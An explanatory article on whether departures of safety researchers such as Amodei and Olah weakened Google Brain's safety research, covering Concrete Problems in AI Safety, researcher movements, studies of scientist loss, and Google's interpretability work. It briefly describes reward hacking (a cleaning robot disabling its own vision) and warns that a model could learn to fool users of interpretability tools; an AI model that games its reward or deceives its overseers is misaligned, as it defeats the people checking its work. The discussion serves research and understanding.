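# Did the departures of safety-minded researchers weaken Google's own safety research?

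## Who left Google Brain between 2016 and 2018, and what were they working on?

Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers with an interest in AI safety left Google Brain, Google's in-house group for deep learning (training large neural networks on data), for OpenAI, then a young nonprofit lab. Some of them later founded Anthropic, an AI company that now competes with both Google and OpenAI. The best known of these founders are Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Chris Olah. Brain was separate from DeepMind, the London AI lab Google bought in 2014, until Google merged the two into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Whether the departures weakened Google's own safety research depends first on how many people left, when they left, and what they had been working on.

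Brain and DeepMind are easy to confuse because both belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Brain, said in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the labs collaborated a lot but were separate in many ways. DeepMind aimed at general-purpose agents, while Brain did basic research on anything that might use machine learning, with machine translation as Olsson's example. DeepMind also worked on safety. According to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*, it announced a project with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for rogue AI barely two weeks before Brain's best-known safety paper came out in June 2016.

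### What counted as safety research

Safety research is technical work intended to keep AI systems from causing unintended or large-scale harm. It includes alignment, which is work on making systems pursue what their designers intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces the outputs it does. Mechanistic interpretability, Olah's speciality, is the study of how the network's internal features and the connections between them produce those outputs. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Google also assesses its models' misuse risks and social effects, which it calls responsibility work and leaves mostly to teams other than its alignment researchers.

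People at the time disagreed about how far this work formed a single field. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that AI safety was "definitely not one field", and that people who proved theorems about decision-making had almost nothing in common, as researchers, with people who trained agents on human feedback. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team who took part in the same interview, divided the problem into two halves, giving a system the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective robustly. His team worked mostly on objectives, while Olsson's team at Brain worked on robustness.

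### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made Google Brain known in this field. Three of its six authors, Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Brain. The others were Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Amodei and Olah were joint first authors, credited with equal contributions. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI credited Google Brain researchers with leading the work.

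Its subject is accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated those as different topics. They also kept away from scenarios about superintelligence, on the ground that talk of extreme cases tends to become speculative and imprecise. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and it gives each of the five problems a homely form:

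- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** the robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess, switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only rarely ask people whether they have lost anything.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot may try out new mopping strategies, but must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
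- **Robustness to distributional shift:** the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer specified the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is correct but impractical to check often. Exploration and distributional shift can cause problems even when the objective is correct, because of how the system learns or the data it learned from.

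The treatment of side effects illustrates the level of the work. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward doesn't account for vases, and nobody can list every fragile thing in advance. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the room's present state, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. But then the robot will resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached had the robot done nothing, although a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

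Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings, using a measure called empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible future actions and its future state. Empowerment measures how precisely the agent can control its surroundings, not how large the consequences are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. They presented these ideas as a research agenda, reviewing earlier work and proposing experiments. They expected the problems to grow as reinforcement learning (training by reward) spread, agents and their environments became more complex, and systems became more autonomous.

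Olah (2016) presented the agenda in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a June 22 post on Google's research blog. He described the five problems as "minor issues today" but important for future systems. They do not include interpretability, the field for which he became known.

The paper came from a close-knit group. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering what safety research to fund, disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisors. Four of the six also either worked at OpenAI when the paper came out or joined later. Schulman already worked there. Christiano, whom the title page places at Berkeley, co-signed OpenAI's own post about the paper, and Brockman welcomed him to the OpenAI team in *Team update* the same year. Amodei and Olah joined afterward.

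### The people who left

Amodei left Brain almost immediately after the June 2016 paper, which lists him there. OpenAI named him among its new staff that August. When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on December 29, 2020, its chief executive Sam Altman thanked him for "the past four and a half years" (quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*), which suggests he started around the end of June 2016, within days or weeks of the paper. He had been a senior research scientist at Brain, where he did deep learning research aimed at extending capabilities, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*, so safety seems to have been only part of his job. At OpenAI he became vice president of research, led the building of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and oversaw several long-term safety teams.

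Olah's move is harder to date because his personal page lists Google Brain, then leading interpretability research at OpenAI, then Anthropic, without giving any years. His move to OpenAI is usually dated to 2018, but that date remains uncertain without a first-hand source. Mané, the third Google author, appears in neither OpenAI's August list nor its next one, so there is no sign that he followed the other two in those months.

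At Google Brain, Geoffrey Irving co-led N2Formal, an effort to get neural networks to prove theorems, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He became a safety researcher later, leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he writes in *Why I joined AISI*. Lists of safety researchers whom Google lost often include him, which is a little misleading, since he worked on theorem proving at Brain and Google later regained him as a safety team leader through DeepMind. He went on to be chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and 80,000 Hours now introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. None of these accounts gives the date he left Brain.

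Tom Brown probably worked at OpenAI, then Brain, then OpenAI again and then Anthropic, which would make him both an arrival at Brain and a departure from it. OpenAI's *Team update* from January 2017 welcomes him as the former co-founder of a start-up and mentions no earlier job at Google. According to The Org's *Tom Brown*, a directory entry that still lists his Brain job in the present tense, he designed attacks and defences for machine learning systems in Brain's adversarial group, and at OpenAI he led the engineering of GPT-3, which came out in May 2020.

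OpenAI also hired from Brain outside safety research. The same January update lists Yaroslav Bulatov, a former Brain engineer who had trained large neural networks and built a system that read house numbers. Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* names Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, as an earlier recruit with a Brain background.

### The people who arrived

Researchers also joined Brain, many of them from OpenAI. Ian Goodfellow had worked at OpenAI before he joined Google, according to The Decoder's *Apple's office policy drives a leading AI researcher to Google's Deepmind*. He was a staff research scientist at Brain by September 14, 2017, when he gave the workshop talk *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017). He led a group there on adversarial techniques, according to his speaker biography, RSA Conference's *Ian Goodfellow*.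 Olsson, whom OpenAI had hired full-time by January 2017, was on Goodfellow's team by November 2018. Carlini (2025) recalls in *Career Update* that he joined Brain in 2018, straight after his PhD, to research machine learning security.

This group studied adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give a completely different label. Olsson admitted to Wiblin and Harris that real systems were unlikely to fail because somebody had nudged every pixel. She valued the work as a toy problem and as evidence that networks do not learn the concepts people hope they do. She also thought the field would have to move on to more realistic attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest along those lines, in which attackers with full access to the model could submit any unambiguous image, and a winning defence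 had to make no confident mistakes.

A dagger in the table marks a date based on a secondary source or on what is commonly reported. OpenAI's two staff updates are undated, so their months come from how OpenAI filed them and their years from surrounding events.

| Person | Work at Brain | Came to Brain | Left Brain | Destination | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Deep learning; *Concrete Problems* | Before June 2016 | June–August 2016 | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder, chief executive) |
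| Chris Olah | Interpretability; *Concrete Problems* | Before June 2016 | 2018† | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder) |
| Dan Mané | *Concrete Problems* | Before June 2016 | No dated move | – | – |
| Yaroslav Bulatov | Training large networks | Undated | By January 2017 | OpenAI | – |
| Geoffrey Irving | Theorem proving | Undated | Undated | OpenAI | DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute; Resolution |
| Tom Brown | Adversarial robustness | After January 2017† | Before May 2020† | OpenAI (return) | Anthropic (co-founder) |
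| Ian Goodfellow | Adversarial robustness (group leader) | By September 2017, from OpenAI | April 2019† | Apple | DeepMind |
| Catherine Olsson | Adversarial robustness | 2017–2018, from OpenAI | By January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Carlini | Adversarial robustness, security | 2018 | March 2025, from Google DeepMind | Anthropic | – |

### Counting the flow

Whether Brain lost more safety researchers than it gained depends on what counts as safety research. In the table, five people left Brain for OpenAI (Amodei, Olah, Bulatov, Irving and Brown, though Brown may have left after 2018), and four joined Brain (Goodfellow, Olsson, Carlini and Brown, who is counted in both groups). Bulatov and Irving were not doing safety research at Brain, and without them arrivals outnumber departures four to three.

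The narrower definition that Amodei and colleagues used in 2016 treated security as a separate topic. An accident in their sense needs no attacker, whereas much of the work in Goodfellow's group assumed one. By that definition, Google Brain lost two safety researchers, Amodei and Olah, and gained none. Olsson and Ziegler would both have objected, since they regarded robustness as part of the safety problem. Their view seems more reasonable, because a classifier that fails when its input changes slightly has not learned what its designers wanted. Still, work on robustness to attack does not substitute for research on objectives or on the inner workings of networks. The people who joined were working on something other than what Amodei and Olah had been known for.

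The gains were also short-lived. Levine (2019) reports in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* that Olsson started at Open Philanthropy in January 2019, and The Decoder reports that Goodfellow moved to Apple that April. Carlini is the only one of the four known to have stayed long.

Of those who left, only Amodei and Olah had leading roles in safety. They were joint first authors of the agenda, and Olah also spoke publicly for it at Google. There is no indication in their biographies that either ran a safety team at Brain. Irving had a leading role in a different field. Brown was an engineer at OpenAI and worked at Brain in a group that Goodfellow led.

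These numbers are small. AI Watch, a database of people in AI safety that Issa Rice develops, lists 199 people with ties to two or more organisations, and only four of them have ties to Google Brain (Amodei, Olah, Brown and Melody Guan). The database is incomplete and omits Olsson's time at Brain, for example, so four is too low. But OpenAI's safety team, which Amodei led and which drew engineers like Ziegler, still had only about six people in November 2018, with a couple more due to join.

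## What would show that the departures weakened Google's research?

Losing two researchers like Amodei and Olah might matter a great deal even to a large lab if nobody else there would do the same work, but otherwise it might hardly matter. The answer also depends on what "weakened" means, which could be at least three things here.

The simplest sign would be that Google had fewer people working on safety, or published fewer safety papers, than it would have without the departures. Staff lists would be the best evidence, since a paper can take two weeks of work or two years. Outsiders rarely get staff lists, so they tend to count papers.

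A lab can also abandon a line of research while publishing more safety papers overall. Most of the safety researchers who joined Brain worked on adversarial robustness, so Brain could have published more safety papers in 2018 than in 2016 and still had nobody working on how to specify objectives. Evidence of this would be a topic that Brain published on before a departure but not afterward, and that nobody else at Google took up. But if the papers stopped before the researcher left, the lab's loss of interest may have caused the departure.

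Finally, safety researchers may have had less say in company decisions, such as which models to release and how much computing power to give safety work. Papers are almost useless as evidence of this. A record of decisions that safety researchers delayed or changed, before and after the departures, would be better. Most such records are internal to Google, and the people who could describe them, Google's managers and the researchers who left, have reasons to give accounts that favour themselves. Neither Amodei nor Olah seems to have run a safety team at Brain, so the loss may be the influence they would have gained later, which is even harder to document.

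Research can weaken in one of these senses but not in another. A company might publish half as many safety papers because its researchers now spend their time testing products before release, yet those researchers might have more influence than before.

### A count that rises while the share falls

Each meaning requires a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened had the researchers stayed, which nobody can observe. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that several safety researchers leave a lab, and that its output before they left and a few years later looks like this:

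| Invented lab | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers a year | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| All papers a year | 200 | 400 | +100% |
| Safety's share | 5% | 3.5% | −1.5 points |

The lab can truthfully announce that its safety output rose by 40%, and a critic can truthfully reply that safety's share of its research fell by almost a third. Had safety kept its 5% share, the lab would now publish 0.05 × 400 = 20 safety papers a year, so it is 6 short. It's tempting to call those 6 papers the cost of the departures, but that requires some strong assumptions:

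- Safety research would have grown as fast as everything else. If the lab doubled in size by hiring people to work on translation, there is no obvious reason why safety should have doubled as well. If safety would otherwise have stayed at 10 papers, the lab is 4 ahead.
- Whoever counted the papers used the same definition of safety in both years.
- Nothing else held safety research back. New management priorities or stricter rules on publishing could also account for 6 papers.
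- The leavers would have gone on doing safety research at the lab, and publishing it.

Suppose the researchers who left had written 2 of the original 10 papers each year. Their absence would directly explain 2 of the missing 6. The other 4 must be missing because the departures affected the people who stayed, because recruits never arrived, or because of something unrelated to the departures. Economists have tried to measure the effect on people who stay.

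### When leading scientists disappear

Researchers choose whom to work with and where, so a group that loses its star may already have been in decline. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying deaths. From a pool of 10,349 elite life scientists, they selected 112 who died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They identified 5,267 of these stars' coauthors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them to coauthors of living stars, based on their careers and publication records up to the star's death.

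Their model of a coauthor's output is

E[y_jt] = exp(β₀ + β₁·AfterDeath_it + f(Age_jt) + δ_t + γ_ij)

where y_jt is the number of papers that coauthor j published in year t, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals they appeared in. AfterDeath_it switches from 0 to 1 the year after star i dies. The other terms allow for the coauthor's career age, the calendar year and the fixed characteristics of each pair. The effect of the death is therefore a proportional change of exp(β₁) − 1.

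Azoulay and colleagues estimated that coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, and they saw no recovery. Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than others, but the star's connections to funding bodies made no clear difference. The researchers concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

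An effect of this size is lasting but small for any one institution. The average star had 47 coauthors, of whom only about 12%, or five or six people, worked at the star's own institution. If each of them lost 5 to 8%, the combined loss would be less than half of one coauthor's output. In the invented lab, 8% of the 8 papers written without the leavers is about 0.6 of a paper, so the leavers' own work and their effect on colleagues would together explain fewer than 3 of the 6 missing papers. This estimate leaves out trainees, whom the study didn't cover, and anyone the leavers would have recruited. Recruitment could matter more than the leavers' own work or their effect on colleagues, since Amodei and Olah both went on to lead teams elsewhere, though Google might not have given them teams to lead.

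In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) studied a much larger loss of researchers. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, including about 14% of physicists, 13% of chemists and 18% of mathematicians. The losses varied widely by department. Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians, but none of its chemists. If nearby colleagues make scientists more productive, those who stayed in the worst-hit departments should have published less than scientists in untouched ones. Waldinger found no evidence that they did. In the published version, Waldinger (2012) adds that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers.

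Waldinger did find that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The whole effect came from pairs who had published together in the previous four years, whereas Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference between recent and older collaborators. If Waldinger is right, the only people at Brain whose work should have suffered much are those who had recently written papers with Amodei or Olah.

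The coauthor result is probably the better guide to Brain. Only about 4% of the German physicists' papers had a coauthor on the faculty of the same university, so nearby colleagues often didn't work together. *Concrete Problems*, by contrast, had three authors from Brain.

The dismissals still harmed German science. Waldinger stresses that the dismissed scientists were often the best in their fields, and that universities could not fill most of the vacancies immediately. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) estimates that a 10% loss of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations and that the reduction persisted, while a 10% loss of physical capital from wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Together, these results suggest that a department suffers mostly from losing the work its departed researchers would have done, and that the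 damage lasts until someone replaces them. Google was free to hire replacements, although few people worked on AI safety in 2016.

Replacements may also take research in a new direction. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field while outsiders published markedly more, drawing on different earlier work. A field can therefore benefit from a loss that hurts the star's collaborators.

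### When researchers only change employer

Waldinger's dismissed scientists mostly emigrated and hardly ever worked again with the colleagues they left behind. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI can still write papers with old colleagues, and anyone at Google can read what the new employer publishes. That makes a departure less damaging than a death, but the leaver also strengthens a competitor, may recruit former colleagues, and may end up somewhere that publishes less. People also choose to leave, often for reasons connected with how their work is going, so comparing a lab before and after an exit doesn't isolate the exit's effect in the way that a sudden death does.

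The best evidence on scientists who move comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, who followed 9,483 elite life scientists and counted citations to work they had done before moving. Papers from the old location cited that work almost as often as before. Patents from the old location cited the scientists' papers less, and the scientists' patents less still. If AI research works the same way, Google's researchers would have kept up with what Amodei and Olah had written, but the company would have found it harder to apply their ideas. For interpretability or alignment that could be a real loss, since the methods have to work on Google's own models.

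Studies of inventors also suggest that departures hurt the place left behind. Zacchia (2018) found that when superstar inventors moved to a new city, their collaborators there produced more patents of their own, while the trend was negative in the city the star had left. Sharoni (2024), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, points to an opposing effect, since an inventor who moves can also help former collaborators learn what people elsewhere are doing.

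Not everything the leavers later produced should be counted as Google's loss. Chandra and Xu attribute 50 to 60% of a life scientist's output to the institution where they work. (The share of this they credit to star colleagues ranges from two thirds in one version of the paper to 20–25% in another.) If something similar holds in AI, Olah would not have produced the same body of work at Google as he did at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) suggests that the institution matters less, because professors' output and citations stayed close to their earlier path after a move. What changed most was whom they worked with. But professors mostly move between similar jobs, whereas Amodei and Olah went to a young lab and then started a company, so their later record is a poor estimate of what they would have done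 at Brain.

Research on the movement of AI specialists has mostly measured other outcomes. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money, and the effect was significant for deep-learning professors. This is evidence that departures can hurt the people the leavers would have taught, a group the study of star deaths did not cover. But founding startups is very different from writing safety papers, and a university that loses a professor is not much like Google.

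*Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the links between about 60 prominent people and around 40 organisations, and treats their moves as a way knowledge spreads and as contributing to some structural shifts in the industry. The map can show where people went, but it doesn't estimate what their old employers would have done had they stayed. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) examines whether a firm's position in the hiring network helps predict its performance. Neither paper measures what happened to a company's safety research after its researchers left.

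### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Without such a study, the obvious alternative is to count safety papers. In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a database of safety research to help donors assess organisations that work on the safety of "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It holds about 360 papers, books and manuscripts from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant safety focus, and about 570 other items that they collected less systematically.

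Riedel and Deibel tried to cover the output of 17 organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI but not Google Brain. Papers by Brain's researchers can still appear in the database, but the analysis excludes work with no link to a listed organisation because Riedel and Deibel couldn't find it reliably. They linked a paper to an organisation mainly through its authors' affiliations, and split the credit equally where there were several. By that rule, *Concrete Problems*, whose lead authors worked at Brain, qualifies for the analysis only because Schulman was at OpenAI.

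Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well. They excluded work that researchers would probably have done without that concern, and gave papers on adversarial examples as a typical case. This rule would exclude much of what Goodfellow's group did at Brain, so a count based on it would make Brain's safety research look small whether or not anybody had left.

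The analysis also offers no usable trend for the organisations it does cover. The listed organisations produced 73 technical safety papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop that Riedel and Deibel could not explain, while output from everyone else in the database rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel decided not to examine how each organisation's output had changed over time, and published only five-year totals for each. They also warned that measuring research by counting papers or citations has "massive" drawbacks.

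A commenter called Jacob, probably Jacob Steinhardt of *Concrete Problems*, objected that the database favoured large organisations. He cited two robustness papers with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database listed the one with DeepMind coauthors and omitted the other, which had four times as many citations. Riedel replied that the bias was toward safety organisations rather than large ones, because he had no efficient way of tracking researchers outside them. Jacob accepted this but still objected that the database covered DeepMind's robustness papers fairly fully while leaving out nearly identical work from elsewhere. Riedel agreed that the rule was hard to apply consistently and said he would drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too. Until someone drops them, any comparison of Brain with DeepMind in this database will exaggerate DeepMind's lead.

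## What happened to interpretability research at Google Brain after Olah left?

Interpretability was a small enough field in the late 2010s that we can track individual researchers instead of relying on paper counts, which can't show whether Brain's safety research became thinner. At Brain, Olah and a few colleagues studied what the individual parts of a network detect. Within two years of his last major article there, that work had moved to OpenAI along with two of his collaborators, and Brain does not seem to have rebuilt it. Google's other interpretability research continued, led mostly by people outside Olah's group.

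### How feature visualization works

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer contains units, usually called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, which is high when the neuron detects whatever it has learned to detect. Feature visualization is a way to find out what that is. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied it to GoogLeNet, a network trained to label photographs. The basic procedure has five steps:

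1. Choose a target a(x), such as the activation of one neuron when the network looks at image x. Olah and his coauthors mostly used a channel, a set of neurons that look for the same thing at every position in the image.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate the gradient ∇a(x), which gives the effect on the activation of a small change in each pixel.
4. Change the pixels slightly in that direction, so that x becomes x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size.
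5. Repeat until the activation is high, then look at the picture.

The network stays the same throughout. Training adjusts a network to suit its pictures, whereas feature visualization adjusts a picture to suit the network.

On its own, this procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. The noise seems closely related to the adversarial examples that Goodfellow's group studied. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Another is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but that also suppresses real edges. Researchers can also use a second model, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. This produces the best-looking results, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came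 from the second model.

Building an image from scratch to activate a neuron helps separate what the neuron responds to from whatever usually appears beside it. Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the neuron most is less reliable, because photographs of one often include the other. A single generated image can still mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and his coauthors generated several images at once and optimised them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur. It even responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

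They also found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, which suggested single neurons might be the wrong unit of study. The alternative is to treat the activations of a whole layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and look for meaningful directions in it. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for instance, gave a black and white mosaic. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed.

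### From neurons to decisions

Feature visualization doesn't show how the network uses what a neuron detects. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined it with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. They multiplied a neuron's activation by the rate at which the score for a class rises with that activation. In an invented example, a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 3, and each extra unit would add 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", so the detector contributes an estimated 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the score. The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so it can be wrong when neurons interact.

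GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neurons, too many for a person to inspect for each photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore grouped neurons that fired together, using matrix factorization, which breaks a large table of numbers into a few components. They had to compute new groups for each photograph.

The article had an explicit safety purpose. It expressed the hope that people could one day give a model feedback on how it reached a decision as well as on the decision itself, which might expose problems that never appeared during training. It also warned that a model trained to look good in such an interface might learn to fool its users. The acknowledgments thanked Amodei, Christiano, Brown and Olsson, among others, for conversations about interpretability and safety, and Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for a "supportive environment" at Brain. Researchers often thank their managers,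 so this is weak evidence of Brain's support, but nothing in the article suggests that Brain had lost interest in the work before Olah left.

### Where the people went

Google's and OpenAI's announcements narrow the date of Olah's move to a period of about a year. When Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* on Google's research blog on March 6, 2018, Olah was a research scientist on the Brain team. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* listed Olah and Ludwig Schubert as authors and thanked Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson as "our co-authors at Google".

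In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what one layer of GoogLeNet detects across a million images. They ran the images through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these million points on a flat map, with similar activations close together, and drew a grid over it. For each cell, they averaged the activations and used feature visualization to turn the average into a picture. The resulting atlas shows animal heads in one region and water or lettering in others.

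The map also exposed mistakes that people could exploit. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the photograph a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each and got the label they intended about 40% of the time, or about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. According to OpenAI, adding noodles to a frying pan made the network label it a wok 45% of the time, and some other patches worked as often as 93% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that automatically generated patches were far more reliable. Their own were interesting because people had designed them from an understanding of the network.

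The division of labour matters more than the success rates in judging what Google lost. Carter, then a software engineer at Google, wrote most of the article and performed most of the experiments, and Johnson inspired the original idea. Schubert analysed the patches, and Olah made what the article calls essential technical contributions. So Google still had people who could lead this kind of work after Olah left.

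That had changed a year later, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) listed all six authors at OpenAI, including Schubert and Carter. The article introduced "circuits", the study of how the connections between neurons carry out recognisable computations. Carter's position is a little unclear, since within months Olah was counting him among friends at other organisations, but he was no longer leading a Google project on features. Alexander Mordvintsev, who had helped to create both DeepDream and feature visualization, stayed at Google but turned to self-organising systems, in which simulated cells grow into patterns. Arvind Satyanarayan had only been a visiting researcher and went to MIT.

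Brain probably suffered more from some of Olah's collaborators joining him than from the others becoming less productive without him, as the coauthors of scientists who died did.

### What became of Lucid and Distill

Olah's group also left behind software and a journal. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did most of the work on Lucid, a library for feature visualization. Olah and Satyanarayan released it in March 2018 with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the article's pictures in a web browser. The code was in the public account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, but according to its documentation (*Lucid*, on the package index Libraries.io), volunteers maintained it and could not offer much technical support.

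After Olah left, OpenAI's staff seem to have done much of the upkeep of the Lucid library. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tensorflow/lucid issues and pull requests* lists several proposed changes from accounts that match Olah and two of his OpenAI colleagues, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. Goh proposed adding CLIP, an OpenAI model, and support for Azure, a cloud service that competes with Google's. Mordvintsev's account appears once. The list doesn't show who approved the changes, so Google may have contributed more than it suggests. Outsiders also came to associate the library with OpenAI. The developers of Lucent, an independent version for the rival framework PyTorch, felt the need to explain in *torch lucent* that they weren't affiliated with Lucid or OpenAI's interpretability team.

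The last release of Lucid came out on March 19, 2021, according to Snyk's *lucid*, three years after the first. It was already out of date by then because it had never supported TensorFlow 2. The repository became read-only on April 10, 2024, according to GitHub's *tensorflow/lucid*. Lucid therefore continued for at least two years after Olah left Google, but probably thanks more to OpenAI than to Google.

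The closure of the journal *Distill* is poor evidence that Olah's exit damaged Google, since it came about three years later and for reasons that had little to do with where he worked. The journal also never really belonged to Google. Carter and Olah (2017), writing in *Distill*, announced it as an independent journal for clear, interactive explanations of machine learning, with OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit YC Research among its partners. By August 2018 it had published only 12 papers, which had attracted over a million readers, and according to Distill (2018), its volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. When the journal stopped in July 2021, Olah helped draft the explanation, which cited burnout, along with doubts about whether such articles needed a journal at all (Distill, 2021).

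### Google's other interpretability research

Been Kim, a Brain researcher, approached the problem from the opposite direction. Feature visualization starts with part of a network and looks for what it detects. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *TCAV*, started with a concept that people already understand and tested whether the network's answers depended on it. To find out whether a classifier relies on stripes when it recognises zebras, a researcher does the following:

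1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. A positive S(x) means that a small step toward "striped" would raise the zebra score.
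5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If it is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8.
6. Repeat with different random pictures, and discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

The last step matters because a linear classifier will find some direction even between two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease, where a doctor can name the signs that should affect the grade and check whether the network uses them.

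The two lines of research were close, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes part of its method as similar to Kim's. Two of Kim's coauthors were also involved with the article. Justin Gilmer was acting editor when Distill published it, and Martin Wattenberg gave feedback on it.

Google researchers also worked on saliency maps, heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares an image x with a blank baseline x′ and assigns pixel i the credit

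IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the score for the class. The integral averages the pixel's effect on the score as the blank image gradually turns into the real one. The credits of all the pixels then add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method accounts for the whole change in the score.

A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its examples. A map that explained the network should change a lot in both tests. Plain gradient maps passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image. But maps from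 Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, changed very little when the researchers randomised the network's higher layers. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Kim and Goodfellow were also co-authors, so some of Brain's robustness researchers contributed to interpretability too.

Google also made tools for people who build or use models. Its Big Picture visualization group joined People + AI Research (PAIR), a larger group that studies how people work with AI. Google's *Big Picture Group* lists the Embedding Projector, for exploring high-dimensional data, and TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that anyone can train in a browser. PAIR later released the What-If Tool, which lets users change an input and see how the prediction changes, and the Language Interpretability Tool, for text models.

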